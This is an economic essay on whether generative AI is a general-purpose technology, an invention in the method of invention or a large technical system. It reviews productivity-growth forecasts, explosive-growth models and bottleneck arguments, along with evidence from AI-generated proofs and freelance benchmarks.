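*The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) draws its evidence on use from a 2025 study by Kunal Handa and colleagues, who matched millions of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to O*NET tasks. Use was most intense in computing and nearly as intense among scientists, both of which also have high exposure scores. But occupations with 87.6% of US employment had a share of conversations no larger than roughly their share of employment. Claude's users may not be typical, but surveys also show that regular use is limited. In late 2025, half of US workers told Gallup that they had used AI at work, but only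 13% used it daily.

Exposure scores so far seem better at predicting where people will start using AI than how far its use will spread. Baily and colleagues also cite a 2026 warning by Yin, Vu and Persico that the scores are highly sensitive to the assumptions behind them.

### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope?

Even a widely used technology may raise growth only for a while. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI*, compare such an invention to the light bulb. If it makes every firm that adopts it 5% more productive, and adoption takes ten years, productivity growth is about half a percentage point higher during those years and then returns to its old rate. A general-purpose technology, such as the electric dynamo, affects growth for longer because people keep finding new applications for it.

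Their remaining class is the invention in the method of invention, a technology that makes research and development more productive. A 2025 working paper by the same group used the microscope as its example. The idea goes back to the economist Zvi Griliches's 1957 study of hybrid corn. Breeders had found a method of crossing corn that they could reuse to produce varieties suited to different places, so the method's value went far beyond any single variety.

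In the terms of the 1992 model, a better general-purpose technology raises what a user's improvement earns, whereas an invention in the method of invention lowers the research cost, *C*(*T*), of making it. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, argue that a technology can do either, both or neither:

| | Not general-purpose | General-purpose |
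|---|---|---|
| **Does not change how research works** | Industrial robots | Robots that sense and react, such as self-driving cars |
| **Changes how research works** | Fixed algorithms for reading brain scans | Deep learning |

To test whether AI is a general-purpose technology, Cockburn and colleagues sorted 95,840 AI publications from 1990 to 2015 into robotics, symbolic systems (programs that follow explicit logical rules) and learning systems. By 2015, nearly two-thirds of AI publications were outside computer science. In medicine, publications on learning systems grew by 123% between 2004–06 and 2013–15, while those on robotics grew by 20% and those on symbolic systems fell. Patents showed no such clear shift towards learning systems.

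These results suggest that learning systems were spreading across the sciences, as a general-purpose technology should. They are weaker evidence on whether learning systems are a method of invention, because a count of papers that use a tool doesn't show whether the tool helped researchers discover more.

Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI is probably both a general-purpose technology and an invention in the method of invention. Their strongest evidence is for continuing improvement. They count an improvement only if it delivers more for the same cost, so a higher test score achieved by spending more on training doesn't qualify. Graphics chips meet this standard. A $349 chip in 2007 could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second, while a $299 chip in 2024 could do 15.1 trillion, almost 60 times as many per dollar.

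As examples of innovation around the technology, they cite ChatGPT, which made OpenAI's existing models much easier to use, and agents such as Claude Code, which can edit and test software. But most of their examples come from AI and software companies. The 1992 definition also requires innovation in the industries that buy the technology, where the evidence is more mixed. In case studies of information, healthcare, finance and electricity, Baily and Kane found rapid adoption in programming, widespread experiments elsewhere and some disappointing results.

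The evidence that generative AI improves research is less direct. About 60 public companies a quarter began mentioning AI in connection with research in 2023, and scientists use Claude heavily. AI-related patents also rose by about half, but they had reached that level by 2019, before ChatGPT. They also reflect research on AI, which doesn't show that AI makes research better. None of these figures measures how much more researchers discover for the same money or time. Baily and colleagues call the overall evidence "suggestive".

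They add that earlier digital technologies, including machine learning, contribute to today's productivity growth. If those contributions are fading, generative AI could be as important as its predecessors and still only maintain the current growth rate.

### Is AI a large technical system instead?

In *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) argue that AI should be classed as a "large technical system" rather than a general-purpose technology. Historians and sociologists use the term for networks such as railways, energy supply and telecommunications, which combine many technologies with the organisations that build and regulate them.

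Some economists argue that AI has many uses but is not widely used. In 2019, AI jobs made up 2.4% of US postings in the information sector and only 0.1% in construction. In a Census survey covering 2017, no more than 3% of firms were using or testing any single AI technology listed. AI also had close substitutes, since companies could still do most of the same work with older software or people.

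Their other main argument concerns how AI improves. The 1992 model has one supplier, whose technology has a single level of quality, *z*. AI depends on algorithms, chips and data, which come from different industries, and its users need different things from each. Makers of self-driving cars want chips that use little power, while drug companies want algorithms they can explain and medical data that privacy rules make hard to obtain. In a large technical system, a part that has fallen behind, called a "reverse salient", can hold up all the others.

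The adoption figures are now out of date. Baily and colleagues report that roughly 17% of firms were using AI in March 2026, according to the Census Bureau's current survey, which is not directly comparable to the earlier figures. In May, 31% of information-sector job postings mentioned AI or related skills, compared with an average of 7% across all sectors. Low early adoption was not strong evidence against AI being a general-purpose technology, since electric motors also spread slowly at first. Vannuccini and Prytkova acknowledged that AI's limited use might reflect its early stage, but they doubted that it would spread the way a single device does.

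The objection that AI has substitutes is also weak. It relies on a stricter definition by Bekar and colleagues, which requires that a general-purpose technology have no close substitutes. The 1992 definition doesn't require this. Even electric motors had a substitute for decades, since factory owners could choose steam instead.

A technology can be both a large technical system and a general-purpose technology. Vannuccini and Prytkova list telecommunications as a large technical system, while Goldfarb and colleagues treat it as an established general-purpose technology. Electricity also fits both descriptions, because electric motors were of little use without power stations and a grid.

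The argument about separate suppliers is harder to answer. If AI's quality depends on chipmakers, model developers and owners of data, the underinvestment that the 1992 model predicts between a supplier and its users can also arise among the suppliers. Government subsidies for chips might then achieve little in medicine, where patient records could be the scarce input.

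## Whether the concept understates or overstates AI's effect on growth

Forecasters who class AI with electricity and computers usually expect it to spread over decades and to add a percentage point or less to annual growth. Some economists think this growth estimate could be far too low, because no earlier general-purpose technology could do research by itself. Others doubt that AI will add even one point.

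### Forecasts built on the comparison

In a February speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) cited Bresnahan and Trajtenberg and described three scenarios. In the first, AI spreads like earlier general-purpose technologies, perhaps a bit faster, and productivity grows at least as strongly as in the late 1990s. In the second, AI agents replace professional workers so quickly that the economy booms while unemployment soars. In the third, progress stalls for lack of data, electricity or capital. Barr thought the evidence so far fitted the first scenario best. He cited an estimate that AI could add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade.

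Forecasts stayed even closer to past growth rates in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026). The median economist expected US GDP to grow by 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, barely above the recent 2.4%. The economists then made forecasts on the assumption that by 2030 AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks and finish years of research in months or days. Their median forecast for the late 2040s rose only to 3.5%, below the 4.06% that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973.

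The reason they gave most often was slow diffusion, with electrification, cars and personal computers as examples. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. But Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement in long-run forecasts was about what very capable AI would do to the economy, so better AI will not settle it without evidence of economic effects.

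Other forecasters start from tasks. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the share of tasks it affects by the average cost saving on each. About 20% of tasks were exposed to AI, but he expected firms to use it profitably for only about 5% within ten years, according to a summary by MIT's Sloan business school. His upper estimate was that AI would raise total factor productivity by 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. If AI affects 5% of tasks, that gain implies an average saving of about 13% on each.

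The OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief used the same method with higher numbers. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, summarise the OECD economists' assumptions roughly as follows: AI could help with 30% of tasks, firms profitably automate 20% of those, and costs fall by 30%. Multiplying the three gives 1.8% over ten years, or 0.18 points a year. The 0.3 to 0.9 points that Barr cited come from a later paper by the same OECD economists. Doubling any input doubles the result, which helps explain why forecasts differ so much. The method counts only savings on tasks, so it leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of research.

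Bontadini and colleagues treat AI as both a general-purpose technology and an invention in the method of invention. They estimate that it could add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the US and about 0.3 points in Europe. They expect more from AI than earlier technologies delivered, mainly because the industry it improves is larger. Steam engine production took about a century to reach 4% of GDP. Software production is already about 4% of GDP in some economies, and all investment in knowledge, including research, design and marketing, is 10 to 15%. A given improvement therefore has a larger effect from the start.

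They also find that software accounted for half of the 1.2-point acceleration in US labour productivity growth between 2012–17 and 2017–24, and take this as a sign that AI is already raising productivity. But the calculation covers all software, so AI's contribution could be much smaller.

### If AI does the research

The definition of a general-purpose technology doesn't imply these modest numbers, because a technology could meet it whether it added half a percentage point to growth or thirty. The low numbers come partly from cautious assumptions about adoption and partly from how much earlier general-purpose technologies added to growth. Computers, for example, arguably added about 0.65 percentage points a year to US total factor productivity growth in the late 1990s.

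People did the inventing for earlier general-purpose technologies, from better motors to new factory layouts. AI might improve its own chips and software while doing much of the co-invention for its users. AI that kept finding new uses for itself could also delay the weakening of complementarity that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expected.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show how much could change if machines did all the research. Let *A* be the level of technology and *S* the number of human researchers:

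yearly increase in *A* = *S* × *A*ᵉ

The exponent *e* describes how existing knowledge affects the search for new knowledge. With a fixed number of researchers, growth stays steady only if *e* is 1, and fades if *e* is lower. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find suggests that *e* is well below 1.

Once machines can do every research task, the stock of capital takes the place of *S*. Better technology makes the economy richer, and a richer economy can build more machines to do research. In the simplest version, capital grows in step with technology, which adds another *A* to the right-hand side:

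yearly increase in *A* = *g* × *A*¹⁺ᵉ

The growth rate is now *g* × *A*ᵉ. Growth is steady when *e* is 0, whereas before full automation it required *e* = 1. It fades when *e* is negative and keeps accelerating when *e* is positive. If *A* starts at 1 and *e* is positive, technology becomes infinite after 1/(*e* × *g*) years. The table shows three paths that start with growth of 2% a year.

| Year | *e* = 0.5: technology (growth) | *e* = 0: technology (growth) | *e* = −0.5: technology (growth) |
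|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |
| 50 | 4 (4%) | 2.7 (2%) | 2.3 (1.3%) |
| 90 | 100 (20%) | 6.0 (2%) | 3.6 (1.1%) |
| 100 | infinite | 7.4 (2%) | 4 (1%) |

No economy can produce infinite output, so the last entry in the explosive column means that something outside the equation must slow growth before year 100. The earlier entries are more useful because they show that the growth rate takes fifty years to double even on the explosive path, so a few years of ordinary growth can't rule that path out.

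In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider whether AI could speed up growth about tenfold, from around 3% a year to around 30%. Part of their argument is the feedback just described. Spending more money can produce more AI workers, whose output pays for still more, but it does not quickly produce more human workers. They add that the AI workforce could expand very fast, and that automating many tasks within a short period would greatly raise output within a few years. Such rapid automation could raise growth for a while even if research did not speed up.

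Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They conclude that none decisively rules it out, but that high confidence in it would be a mistake. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if developers build AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey started from a similar supposition and forecast annual growth of 3.5%.

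### Bottlenecks

Economists who doubt that AI will cause explosive growth usually accept that it could become extraordinarily good at some tasks, but they object that an economy also needs the others. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task's output can make up for less of another's. Every task is essential if this elasticity is below one.

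Suppose an economy has two equally weighted groups of tasks and an elasticity of 0.5. Output is then

1 ÷ (0.5/*X*₁ + 0.5/*X*₂)

where *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the amounts that each group produces. If both are 1, output is 1. Raising *X*₁ to 10 lifts output to 1.82, and raising it to 100 lifts output to 1.98. Even unlimited productivity in the first group can only double output, because the second group is still producing what it did before.

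Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this reasoning to the US economy. When the elasticity is 0.5, unlimited productivity in tasks that account for a share *s* of costs multiplies output by 1/(1 − *s*). Software is about 2% of GDP, so unlimited productivity in software would raise output by about 2%. They assume that all the work a person could do remotely on a computer accounts for a third of GDP, so unlimited productivity in that work would raise output by 50%.

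They choose an elasticity of 0.5 because studies of how easily capital can replace labour typically find values around there. The share of US income that goes to computers also supports a value below one, because it has fallen from about 4.3% in 2000 to 3.0% even though computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace everything else, businesses would probably have devoted more of their spending to it. But the result is sensitive to this choice. With an elasticity of 0.75, perfecting remote work would more than triple output, and with an elasticity of one the gain would have no limit.

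Output could also grow quickly before reaching a limit. If the 50% gain arrived over ten years, it would add about 4 percentage points to annual growth, several times the figure in most forecasts.

Jones and Tonetti simulate how quickly the gains might arrive in an economy that gradually automates both production and research, using a model fitted to US data since 1950. Income per person is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been at a constant growth rate, and 19% higher by 2060. They run one version in which machines eventually do everything, one in which people always keep 3% of tasks, and one in between. The three are almost impossible to tell apart for the first 75 years. Growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year in the version where people keep some tasks permanently, and becomes explosive in the other two.

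The middle version behaves roughly like the equation above with *e* = 0.4. If growth started at 1.4% a year, technology would become infinite after 1/(0.4 × 0.014), or about 178 years.

This is a good argument against expecting an explosion soon just because one is mathematically possible. It is weaker evidence about AI itself, because the simulation's parameters are based on the assumption that automation will continue much as it has since 1950. When Jones and Tonetti add a single 25% increase in research productivity, the gain by 2040 rises from 4% to 22%. They also estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines performed in each year, and they warn that their numbers are preliminary and likely to change.

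Some bottlenecks would remain even if machines did every task. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing in a pond, where a better fisherman doesn't change how many fish there are. If the easy discoveries are gone, *e* could be negative for AI too. Physical laws also set limits. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved modestly and thermodynamics leaves little room for more. But AI may have an advantage where the limit is how much a person can learn. Scientists must learn more and more before they can add anything new, and an AI system might absorb far more of that knowledge than any person can.

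### The case that the label overstates AI

The usual list of general-purpose technologies leaves out those that looked just as promising and then disappointed. The average gain from the technologies on the list is therefore too high a forecast for a new candidate such as AI.

Acemoglu's estimate shows one way a candidate general-purpose technology could add less to growth than expected. He excludes three-quarters of the tasks exposed to AI because firms can't profitably use it for them within ten years. Even wide adoption might not raise growth much. In his scenario of stalled progress, Barr suggests that AI could end up like email or search engines, which nearly every office needs but which aren't necessarily revolutionary by themselves. He also agrees with Baily and colleagues that AI might only keep growth at its usual rate.

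Acemoglu's figures also cover only ten years and rest on early studies of what AI could do, so they provide little evidence about systems that can take on whole projects. A small effect in the first decade could still be followed by a large one in the third, as happened with electric motors.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take a position between the two camps. They call AI a "transformative general-purpose technology" and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast society feels the effects. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) made a similar argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They counted even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, in contrast to visions of AI as a superintelligent being.

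Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Many sceptics stop there, but Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether regulators could make trials faster, for instance by allowing some testing in computer simulations. Forecasts that take the delays of electrification as given leave out this possibility. If institutions cause much of the delay, AI's effect on growth depends partly on whether governments and firms reform them.

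### AI as researcher and freelancer

The case for explosive growth depends on AI doing research, and mathematics offers the clearest evidence that it can. In November 2026 a system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. A month later Google DeepMind's agents, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*.

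Charles Jones has noted that a step in one of the explosive-growth proofs in his chapter with Aghion and colleagues is wrong. He credits the economist Phil Trammell with a correct proof and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro with an "elegant" one.

These proofs show that machines can now do work that recently needed exceptional researchers. In the equation, they are evidence that capital can replace *S*, at least in mathematics. They are much weaker evidence about *e*, which depends on whether each further discovery takes more effort than the last. Measuring *e* would require a record of how much computing each successive advance required. Mathematics is also unusually easy to automate because a computer can check a finished proof. A system can easily discard thousands of failed proofs, while a drug developer may need a laboratory experiment to reject each failed candidate.

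Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily checked work and on open-ended work. They had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is evidence that AI cannot yet run the whole research process, though the result is early and the team plans to repeat the test with newer models.

Evidence on ordinary paid work has changed faster. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for its own model and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

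That remarkable improvement makes forecasts based on what AI could do in 2023 look dated. But clients still have to spend time checking the projects to find out which four in ten succeeded. A freelance project also comes with instructions, whereas much of co-invention consists of deciding what a firm should do differently and then persuading people to do it.

Even a perfect score on the index would not show how much bottlenecks limit growth. The index covers the kind of remote work that Jones and Tonetti value at a third of GDP, so the effect on total output would still depend on how easily more of that work could substitute for everything else.
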